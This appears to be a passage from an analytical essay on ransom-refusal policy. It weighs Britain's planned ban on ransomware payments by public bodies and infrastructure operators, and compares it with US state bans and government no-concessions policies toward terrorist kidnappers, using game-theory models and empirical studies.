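Victims can't check whether attackers have deleted stolen files as promised. Police who seized LockBit's servers in 2024 found data belonging to victims who had already paid. That year, the American company Change Healthcare paid $22 million to a group whose software had been used in the attack by an affiliate. The group kept the affiliate's share and disappeared. The affiliate said he still had the data, and a second gang then demanded another payment. Even if the group that receives the payment intends to keep its promise, paying isn't enough when somebody else holds the files.

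### The British ban

In January 2025, the British government began consulting on a proposed ban on ransomware payments by public bodies, such as schools, councils and hospitals, and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. The Home Office wanted criminals to learn that "the UK does not pay", which would be a refusal policy on a national scale.

The ban would cover few organisations directly. The Home Office counted about 12,485 public bodies. It had no strict definition of critical infrastructure, so it assumed that 1% of private organisations, or 26,668, would qualify. Together these make up about 1.5% of the country's organisations, though many are larger than average and could pay larger ransoms.

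The Home Office's central estimate of the cost was £2.1 million over ten years, for running the scheme and reading the guidance. The estimate left out the extra losses of victims who might have recovered more cheaply by paying, because the evidence on them was mixed. The Home Office expected attacks to continue until criminals learned that these organisations wouldn't pay, but it didn't estimate how long that would take. If it took several years, the omitted losses could easily exceed £2.1 million.

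The Home Office also didn't put a value on the expected benefits, because it couldn't predict how criminals would behave. As illustrations, it estimated that halving the chance of another WannaCry, a 2017 attack that disrupted British hospitals, would save £4.6 million over ten years. Halving the chance of a major cyberattack on the electricity grid in south-east England would save £480 million.

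Neither example is much help in judging a payment ban. WannaCry spread by itself, without anyone choosing each victim, and the British and American governments blamed North Korea for it. The grid scenario wasn't specifically about ransomware, and an attacker who mainly wanted to cut off the power wouldn't care whether the electricity company was allowed to pay.

The government published the results of its consultation in July 2025, in the Home Office's *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025). Of the roughly 230 people and organisations that answered the survey, 72% supported the ban, 68% thought it would reduce criminals' income, and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered. Among respondents from infrastructure and the public sector, 79% thought it would deter attacks, compared with 54% of the others.

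The respondents chose to take part, and the Home Office warns that they don't represent the public or organisations as a whole. Even a representative survey of potential victims couldn't show what gangs would do.

The ban was not yet law in early December 2026, although ABI Research's *U.K. Government Bans Ransomeware Payouts from Public Bodies and Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2025) had described it as already in place. On 3 December the Cabinet Office confirmed that the government would include it in a forthcoming National Security Bill. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites a BBC report that the ban will also cover attacks that only steal data, and that organisations that break it will face sanctions, including fines.

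The government has scaled back its other plans. Martin (2026) reports in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that only medium and large organisations will have to report attacks, within 72 hours of discovering them. The announcement didn't mention an earlier proposal to make victims outside the ban notify officials before paying, so that the government could block some payments.

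### Whether gangs would notice

Jamie MacColl, a cybersecurity researcher at RUSI, doubts that a partial ban will make Britain less attractive to criminals. He told *The Times* that "most cybercriminals are not discerning" and won't take a limited British ban into account (RUSI, *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime*, 2025). He thinks it would probably take a full ban to make them notice.

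Many participants at a RUSI workshop in February 2025 had similar doubts. MacColl and colleagues report that most of the 38 came from industry, including infrastructure operators, insurers, law firms and companies that help victims respond to attacks. One participant argued that even a gang that chose its targets would be unlikely to understand how Britain defines critical infrastructure. Some of these firms earn money from ransomware cases, so they may not be neutral, but they also know a lot about how gangs behave.

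The government may have made it harder for attackers to know whom the ban covers. It plans to tell infrastructure operators privately that they are covered, and won't publish a full list for security reasons. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is barred from paying, and a government spokesperson didn't respond. Gangs can recognise a hospital or a school without a list, so the secrecy matters more for private infrastructure firms.

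MacColl's account of how attackers get in is well supported. But the official assessment of opportunism concerns initial access, and a gang could still drop a victim after discovering that the victim can't pay. Some gangs clearly take laws into account. The Home Office notes that they have considered the size of British data-protection fines when setting their demands. Many strains of ransomware from Russian-speaking gangs also check a computer's language settings and won't run on machines in Russia or some neighbouring countries, probably because local police might otherwise investigate.

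These examples show that gangs can take a victim's country into account when it affects their income or safety. A ban on ransom payments by all British victims would be much easier for them to recognise than one that depends on a victim's legal status. But gangs may not change their behaviour for one country if few of its victims pay anyway.

### Cutting profits without being noticed

Supporters of the ban can answer that it will cut gangs' profits whether or not the gangs notice it. Attackers who don't distinguish between victims, such as a gang that sends a demand to every firm in a country, may still give up if too many victims refuse. Each refusal then helps other potential victims, and this kind of benefit to others is a standard reason for governments to step in. Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright made this case in *To pay or not* (2019), which adapts game-theoretic models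 of kidnapping to ransomware.

A partial ban could reduce a gang's profits very little. Participants in the RUSI workshop thought that British victims probably make up less than 10% of the world total. If they make up 5%, and the ban covers a fifth of them, it applies to 1% of a gang's victims. If those victims used to pay as often as others, the gang would lose about 1% of its income.

A simple pricing model shows how a ban on paying would affect the number of attacks. Suppose victims' maximum payments are spread evenly between nothing and $1 million, and a gang can't tell who would pay more. It earns most by demanding $500,000, which half of victims will pay, for an average of $250,000 per attack. If a ban stops 1% of victims from paying, regardless of how much they would have paid, the best demand is still $500,000, but the average falls to $247,500. Only attacks that cost the gang between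 $247,500 and $250,000 stop being profitable.

If bans covered half of all victims worldwide, the average would fall to $125,000 and many more attacks would stop. The argument about profits is therefore much stronger for an international ban than for a British one. A British ban could still do some good if other countries followed its example.

The ban will probably cut gangs' income by even less, because many of the public bodies it covers already refuse to pay. Central government funds can't be used to pay ransoms, and in some of its calculations the Home Office assumes that public bodies don't pay at all. Any loss of income would then come mainly from private infrastructure firms.

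### Who gets attacked instead

A gang that notices the ban may attack someone else. Suppose an affiliate has access to 100 networks, ten of which belong to organisations the ban covers, and has time to attack 40. Without the ban, a quarter of all victims pay $400,000 each.

| Situation | Attacks on covered organisations | Attacks on others | Affiliate's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 4 | 36 | $4m |
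| Ban, but he can't tell who is covered | 4 | 36 | $3.6m |
| Ban, and he avoids covered organisations | 0 | 40 | $4m |

If the affiliate can't tell which victims the ban covers, the ban costs him money but doesn't protect hospitals from him. If he can tell, the ban protects hospitals, but he earns as much as before by attacking other victims. MacColl's objection applies to the first case and the worry about displacement applies to the second, so both objections can't hold for the same attack.

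A ban could achieve both aims if the affiliate had enough time to attack all 100 networks. If he avoided the covered organisations, he would lose their payments and have no other victims to attack in their place. The number of attacks a ban displaces therefore depends on whether gangs run out of time or victims first.

The Home Office considers displacement to other victims a low risk because attackers are opportunistic. That argument is reasonable, but it also weakens the government's claim that the ban will make covered organisations, such as hospitals, less attractive targets, since both effects depend on attackers choosing their victims carefully.

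In RUSI's 2026 commentary *To Fight Ransomware, Turn to Incident Response Professionals*, Rob Knake and Sezaneh Seymour expect gangs to move to victims outside the ban. They give the example of a local grocer who can't process card payments after an attack and is much less able to cope than an infrastructure firm. The Home Office replies that such a shift would still reduce the danger to critical services. An attack on a grocer instead of a hospital may well be better for the country, but it still harms the grocer.

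The government has promised £90 million for small and medium-sized businesses alongside the ban, so some of these new victims could get help. Participants in the RUSI workshop were also worried about schools and councils, which would lose the option of paying and often lack the money to recover quickly. Several thought the government should improve its support for these bodies before introducing a ban.

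Gangs might also retaliate. RUSI's *Ransomware*, a 2025 commentary by Thomas Barrett and three co-authors, argues that ransomware-as-a-service groups could step up attacks on Britain to discourage other countries from copying it. They would be acting like the adversary who destroys known refusers to keep its other victims compliant.

Ransomware groups might retaliate against British victims who refuse to pay, in order to discourage other countries from adopting or keeping bans, but each group has reason to leave the retaliation to others. A group with a tenth of the market would have to put in all the time and money for its own attacks, and would get only about a tenth of the benefit if other countries gave up on bans. Affiliates have even less reason to spend time on victims who won't pay. The danger would be greater if a single group dominated the market, as LockBit did for a while.

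### When refusing could cost lives

A ban is hardest to defend when a hospital can't treat patients without its computers. In June 2024, attackers disabled systems at Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for hospitals in London. By late September, two hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to the Home Office. King's College Hospital later said the disruption had contributed to a patient's death.

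In the government's consultation, 43% of respondents favoured exceptions to a ban and 40% opposed them. Supporters mostly had in mind threats to life, national security or critical services. One suggested allowing payment only with high-level approval, and only when nothing else could prevent a catastrophe.

MacColl and colleagues point out that attackers could use any exemption to insist that a victim was allowed to pay. Attackers could also create the conditions for an exemption. If a gang gets nothing for locking a hospital's billing system but $1 million for endangering patients, the exemption rewards the more dangerous attack. An exception for accidental threats is safe when the threatener can't fake an accident, but preventing fakes doesn't make an emergency exemption safe if a gang can cause a real emergency.

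A ban without exemptions avoids this incentive only if gangs believe the government will stick to it. If patients' lives were at stake, ministers might let a hospital pay or decline to punish it afterwards. A gang that expected this would attack despite the law, and patients would be at risk until ministers decided. Backup systems and paper procedures that let hospitals keep working would reduce the danger to patients and the pressure to pay.

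Some organisations might evade the ban. Several workshop participants thought large private infrastructure companies would try to pay through foreign offices or subsidiaries. If gangs came to expect secret payments, they would have less reason to avoid these companies, and the companies that obeyed the law would suffer too.

### Bans in North Carolina and Florida

Two American states have banned public bodies from paying ransoms. North Carolina's law, passed in 2021, forbids state agencies and local governments from paying attackers who have encrypted their data, or communicating with them. The ban on communication resembles Schelling's suggestion that a target can protect itself by becoming unreachable. Florida banned payments by state agencies, counties and municipalities in 2022.

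Attacks on public bodies continued. In 2024, for example, a gang called RansomHub published data it had stolen from Florida's Department of Health. The gang may not have known about the state's ban on paying, may have expected the state to break it, or may have thought that publishing the data would frighten other victims. We can't tell from one attack how many others the law prevented.

Counting attacks before and after a ban is a weak test of its effect unless that effect is large. Suppose a state's public bodies suffer an average of ten attacks a year, with random variation. If a ban reduced the average to eight, researchers would need about 17 years of records both before and after it to be reasonably confident that the fall wasn't due to chance. If it reduced the average to five, they would need only two or three years on each side. They would also have to allow for changes in security,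 policing and reporting, perhaps by comparing the state with similar ones.

Even a good study of these two states might not show what a ban would do in Britain. Each state is a small part of the American market, and neither ban covers private companies in general. A finding of no effect would support MacColl's view that gangs ignore narrow bans, but would reveal little about a national or international ban.

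### What the figures reveal about the attackers

Most ransomware attackers seem to want money, and many don't choose a victim before breaking in. This suggests that a single organisation's refusal to pay seldom prevents the first intrusion. Nobody knows how often it leads a gang to leave before encrypting anything, because a victim may never notice an intruder who lost interest.

Attacks on organisations that don't pay don't by themselves show whether refusing to pay deters gangs. A gang may attack a known refuser because the gang ignores victims' policies, hasn't checked them, or doesn't believe the refusal. It may also expect to profit by selling stolen data or using it for fraud, which would give it a reason to attack even if nobody ever paid a ransom.

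Trends in the number of attacks are also hard to interpret. The Home Office reported that the number of British victims named on gangs' websites had doubled since 2022. This doesn't show that refusal fails to discourage gangs, because gangs mostly name victims who haven't paid, and Coveware's figures suggest that payment rates were falling over much the same period. If 1,000 organisations are attacked each year and the share that pays falls from 50% to 25%, the number of refusers rises from 500 to 750 with no increase in attacks.

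By contrast, ransomware incidents reported to Britain's data-protection regulator fell by a third, from 895 in the first three quarters of 2023 to 600 in the same period of 2024. These figures are also an imperfect count of attacks, because many victims don't report them and one attack on a supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

Little is known about how many ransomware incidents occur, and the government's own estimates range from 858 to 13,002 a year. To allow for unreported attacks on private organisations, the Home Office divided the number of reported incidents by its assumed payment rate. This assumes that the share of victims who report attacks is the same as the share who pay, and there is no obvious reason why it should be.

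Mandatory reporting could produce better evidence. Officials could compare attacks on infrastructure firms covered by the ban with attacks on similar firms outside it. If attacks fell only among covered firms, gangs would probably be responding to the ban. If attacks continued but gangs stopped sooner after learning that a victim couldn't pay, this would suggest that they break in without checking whether a victim can pay and then become more selective. To tell these apart, officials would need to record how far each attack went, as well as whether the victim paid.

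## Refusing ransom for hostages

Governments were refusing to pay kidnappers long before they were refusing to pay ransomware gangs. The United States and Britain say they make no concessions to terrorists who hold their citizens. Several other European governments deny paying ransoms but, according to many news reports, do pay them. This difference lets researchers compare how often terrorists kidnap people from each group of countries and what happens to the hostages.

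### When a pledge to refuse prevents kidnapping

A no-concessions policy applies the deterrence argument to a whole country. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) used a simple game to work out when a government would want to commit to such a policy. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, and more spending makes an attempt to seize hostages more likely to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to try. If they succeed, the government either gives in or refuses.

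Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, list four conditions that the pledge depends on:

- The terrorists believe it.
- The government knows in advance what refusing will cost.
- The terrorists gain only if the government gives in.
- The government spends enough on protection to stop attempts from succeeding.

If the first three conditions held exactly, the fourth would be unnecessary, because nobody would make an attempt that couldn't gain them anything. Protection matters because the other conditions often fail.

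Let *f* be the chance that an attempt fails and *q* the chance that the government gives in if it succeeds. The captors gain *G* from a concession, get *R* from a refusal, and lose *L* if the attempt fails. They should try if

(1 − f)(qG + (1 − q)R) > fL.

Suppose *G* is 10, *L* is 5 and a quarter of attempts fail. Kidnappers who want only money, and who lose 2 if the government refuses, will try if they think the chance of a concession is above about 31%, so they won't try if they believe the pledge. But kidnappers who gain 2 from a refusal, because of the publicity, will try even when they are certain the government will refuse.

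Refusing can still help against captors who want publicity. In this example, they would give up if protection raised the failure rate from 25% to 30%. If they expected the government to give in every time, protection would deter them only if it stopped more than two-thirds of attempts. Neither refusal nor protection deters people who would count their own deaths as martyrdom, since they gain even when an attempt fails. When Cartwright and colleagues adapted the game to ransomware, they left out gains from refusal because they found it hard to see what criminals would gain without a ransom.

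The pledge can also fail because terrorists don't believe it. A government makes it before knowing who the hostages will be, and may later find keeping it worse than breaking it. In 1974 Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren held at Maalot, and in 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages. Terrorists who expect such concessions have a reason to look for hostages whom the government couldn't bear to lose. Lapan and Sandler propose that the government bind itself, for instance through a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for giving in.

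### Why captors may ignore the American policy

The American policy grew out of a single crisis, according to Jenkins's *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), a paper for the research organization RAND. In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded the release of prisoners, including the man who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. President Nixon, answering a question from reporters, said that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard the news and killed two Americans and a Belgian a few hours later. Nixon's answer then became general policy.

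The policy binds only the government. Families and employers can pay, and other governments have often made concessions to free Americans. Jenkins writes that captors might take Americans anyway because they don't know about the policy, don't believe it, or don't care.

The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 and probably didn't understand the no-ransom policy. Unknown perpetrators carried out another 118. Jenkins thinks most of those perpetrators were criminal gangs who wanted cash and didn't mind whether it came from a government or a family.

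These gangs may be responsive threateners, so it would be a mistake to count them as unconditional committers. Washington's refusal doesn't deter them because they never expected Washington to pay, but they might stop if families and employers refused too.

Other captors can get what they want without payment. Jenkins mentions groups that use hostages as shields against bombing, want to scare off foreign investors, or make impossible demands so they can blame a government for the hostages' deaths. In Lebanon in the 1980s, holding Americans protected the captors from retaliation and gave them influence in the civil war.

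### Whether concessions encourage kidnapping

Brazil and Uruguay provide an early comparison. In September 1969, Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador. Guerrillas then seized a Japanese consul general and the German and Swiss ambassadors, and Brazil freed 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. Uruguay refused similar demands, but kidnappings continued there too, many of them for publicity and with no demands.

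Argentina's government also refused, so the guerrillas turned to companies, which paid. Ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusal may have protected officials but put business executives at greater risk. Kidnappings had declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s, which RAND's researchers attributed more to the suppression of the guerrilla groups than to any policy on concessions.

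Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, used statistics to look for an effect. Their model treats the number of kidnappings in each period as varying randomly around an average, and estimates when that average shifted. They applied it to three groups of countries and examined how terrorists' success in winning concessions affected later kidnappings. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which somebody made a concession:

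| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, except Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues found that terrorists' successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over 1978–2013 as a whole. They claim that there would have been more kidnappings of Americans and Britons if the two governments had given in. They don't claim that refusing makes people safe, because terrorists still kidnap Americans and Britons for publicity or out of grievance.

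This is the best evidence that many captors respond to concessions, but it has limits. Eight of the ten countries that reportedly pay are also in the European Union group, so the results for those two groups aren't independent. The recorded difference in behavior is also smaller than the labels suggest, since captors won concessions in fewer than a quarter of cases even for hostages from "paying" countries.

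An earlier study, Arin, Feess and Reich's *Negotiating with terrorists* (2011), reached a similar conclusion with different methods. It covers 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries and territories between 1978 and 2005. Governments or others negotiated in about a third of cases, and terrorists got at least part of what they wanted in 16%. The study combines the numbers of attacks, deaths and hostages into one index and compares each country with itself over time. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of cases negotiated was associated with a rise of about 10% in the total used to calculate the index.

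Arin and colleagues' figures don't support their further conclusion that failed negotiations are even worse than successful ones. They found that a 1% rise in the negotiation rate raised the index by 0.72%, while a 1% rise in the success rate raised it by 0.37%. But successes are half as common as negotiations, so a 1% rise in the success rate is half as many percentage points. A rise of 10 percentage points in either rate had nearly the same effect. Their monthly data for individual countries were also mixed, with attacks rising after negotiations in Iraq and Lebanon but falling in Colombia.

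### What happens to the hostages

*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a report by the policy institute New America, uses public sources to trace what happened to 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. Among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81% of those from European Union countries other than Britain went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Captors murdered 90 of the 1,185, including 55 Americans and Britons.

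Some of the gap comes from missing information. Of the American hostages, 43% had died, were still captive or had unknown outcomes, compared with 19% of all Western hostages. Without the unknown outcomes, the figures fall to 28% and 12%, but the American figure is still more than twice the overall Western one.

In Syria, ISIS released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages. It murdered three of its four American hostages, and the fourth died in captivity. Differences between terrorist groups can't explain this, because ISIS held all of them. ISIS may have hated Americans more, but Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of the West Point military academy, whose 2015 study Jenkins discusses, point out that jihadists are also hostile to France, yet release far more French hostages than American ones.

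France is a weaker test of refusal because, after 2010, it tried both to pay less and to attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's records came after a failed raid that year, but five of those deaths resulted from the raid, later rescue attempts, or reprisals for them. The French figures therefore can't show how dangerous refusing to pay is by itself.

Captors who expect no ransom can still use a hostage to get money for others. Jenkins notes that kidnappers with many captives may kill some to make the remaining families pay quickly. Reinhard Selten, who devised the chain-store puzzle, also modeled kidnapping, and the version of that model in Cartwright and colleagues' paper shows why killing may pay. If we ignore the chance of arrest, the most profitable ransom is

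aW / (1 + a),

where *W* is the most the family would pay for certain safety and *a* is the chance, in the family's eyes, that the captor will kill the hostage if it offers nothing. For a family with a *W* of $1 million, raising *a* from 25% to 75% raises the best ransom from $200,000 to about $430,000. A captor who murders a hostage from a refusing country may raise *a* for everyone else's family.

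### Why the studies seem to disagree

New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens are kidnapped by terrorists. Captors took 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. Jenkins also found no correlation in the longer record, but Brandt and colleagues found that concessions led to more kidnappings.

These findings can all be true. New America compares totals between countries, while Brandt and colleagues estimate how many more kidnappings there would have been after concessions. Totals also depend on how many people kidnappers could reach. If dangerous regions contained five times as many Americans as French citizens, New America's figures would mean that each French citizen was about three times as likely as each American to become a hostage. If the numbers were equal, each American would have been more than one and a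 half times as likely as each French citizen. None of these studies has data on how many people of each nationality were exposed.

Captors often don't know a victim's nationality beforehand. Loertscher and Milton conclude that jihadists mostly take hostages opportunistically, and that a hostage's nationality affects what happens next. Some criminal gangs seize anyone they can and sell the captives to terrorists. *Four Myths About Ransoms* reports that ISIS waited until at least November 2013, months after seizing the 17 hostages it held in Syria, to demand ransom for them. Like many ransomware attackers, such captors choose what to demand only after they have a victim. But a hacker may leave if the victim can't pay, whereas a terrorist group may still benefit from killing a hostage.

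Selection effects complicate both kinds of study. Suppose 80 of 100 groups want money and kill one hostage in ten, while the other 20 want publicity and kill seven in ten. If each group takes one hostage from a country that pays, 22 hostages die. If the groups that want money avoid a country that refuses to pay, the other 20 still take one hostage each and kill 14. The refusing country's death rate is 70% instead of 22%, even though refusing has saved eight lives. This effect may explain part of the American death rate, but it can't explain the ISIS cases in Syria, where the same group held hostages of both nationalities.

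The statistical studies have a different weakness, which is that a strong group in a lawless area can both win concessions and kidnap more people even if the concessions don't cause the kidnappings. Jenkins mentions that after 2001 al-Qaeda was operating in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons.

Secret payments make the record even less clear. If researchers count a secretly paid case as a refusal, paying and refusing countries will usually look more alike than they are. Captors may make the opposite mistake and assume a ransom was paid when none was, so a government can refuse every time and still lack a reputation for refusing. When an al-Qaeda affiliate released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis in 2014 after negotiations with Qatar, everyone involved denied that there had been a ransom, but many people suspected one.

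Officials and commentators have made stronger claims for the policy than this record supports. In 2012 a senior US Treasury official said that kidnappers preferred not to take Americans or Britons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US Government Will Not Pay Ransom* makes the same claim about Americans but describes the evidence as largely anecdotal.

By a rough calculation, refusing ransom could lead to fewer kidnappings but more deaths. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Westerners. Suppose such groups take 100 hostages from a paying country and kill 12. If concessions cause 87% more kidnappings, the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues, refusing would reduce the number of hostages to about 53. If the groups killed them at the same rate as American hostages, about 25 would die.

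On these figures, refusing saves hostages' lives only if it keeps the death rate below about 22%. The 47% rate is surely due in part to hatred of America, so the calculation overstates the harm that refusing does to hostages. It also leaves out the people terrorists kill with weapons bought with ransom money. Jenkins considers those deaths a reason to refuse even if refusing deters nobody.

### Treating captors differently

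A government could reduce these losses by refusing captors whom refusal deters and paying the rest. Zartman (2003), in *Negotiating with terrorists*, distinguishes "contingent" terrorists, who threaten to harm hostages unless they get what they want, from "absolute" ones, such as suicide hijackers, with whom there is nothing to negotiate. Absolute terrorists are payment-proof attackers, but contingent terrorists include both responsive threateners and unconditional committers. The distinction therefore helps a government judge whether paying could save a hostage, but not whether refusing would have prevented the kidnapping.

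Even the easier distinction can be hard to draw in time. Until 2001, the standard response to a hijacking was to fly where the hijackers wanted and deal with them after landing. This protected passengers as long as the hijackers wanted to land. The September 11 hijackers did not, but crews might not have been able to tell this from how the hijackings began.

Captors also have reasons to disguise themselves. Jenkins describes criminals who pose as terrorists to gain leverage, and guerrillas who kidnap on the side to enrich themselves. Sandler and Arce discuss a later model by Lapan and Sandler (1993), in which a government can't tell how strong a terrorist group is and judges it by its first attacks. The government may do better by giving in to groups whose attacks exceed some level than by never giving in. But a weak group can then spend most of its resources on early attacks to look strong,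 so the government will sometimes surrender to a group it could have outlasted. Good intelligence makes such mistakes less likely.

The American government already treats some captors differently from others. It has exchanged prisoners with the Taliban, which it hadn't designated a terrorist group, and it lets families pay ransom to criminals. Jenkins thinks these distinctions make sense only in light of American history and look inconsistent to outsiders. If captors can't tell whether a policy of refusal applies to them, it will deter few of them.

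The evidence for treating captors differently after a kidnapping is stronger than the evidence for announcing in advance who will get paid. Paying contingent captors seems to save hostages. But a group that would have seized this hostage anyway may still depend on ransoms, as al-Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen did. Each payment then helps fund the next kidnapping, even if refusing to pay would not have prevented any kidnapping so far.

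Governments can also deter kidnapping by punishing kidnappers, which doesn't require knowing what kind of captor they face. American families routinely pay ransoms in ordinary kidnappings at home, yet such kidnappings are rare because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Brazil released prisoners in response to each kidnapping, then cracked down on the groups responsible, reportedly arresting 8,000 people around the time of the Swiss ambassador's kidnapping. The guerrillas were eventually defeated, but Brazil's methods included torture and arbitrary arrest, and the demands kept growing until the crackdown worked. Punishment may also be less effective against religious extremists. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally didn't reduce kidnappings in the period they studied, when such groups predominated.
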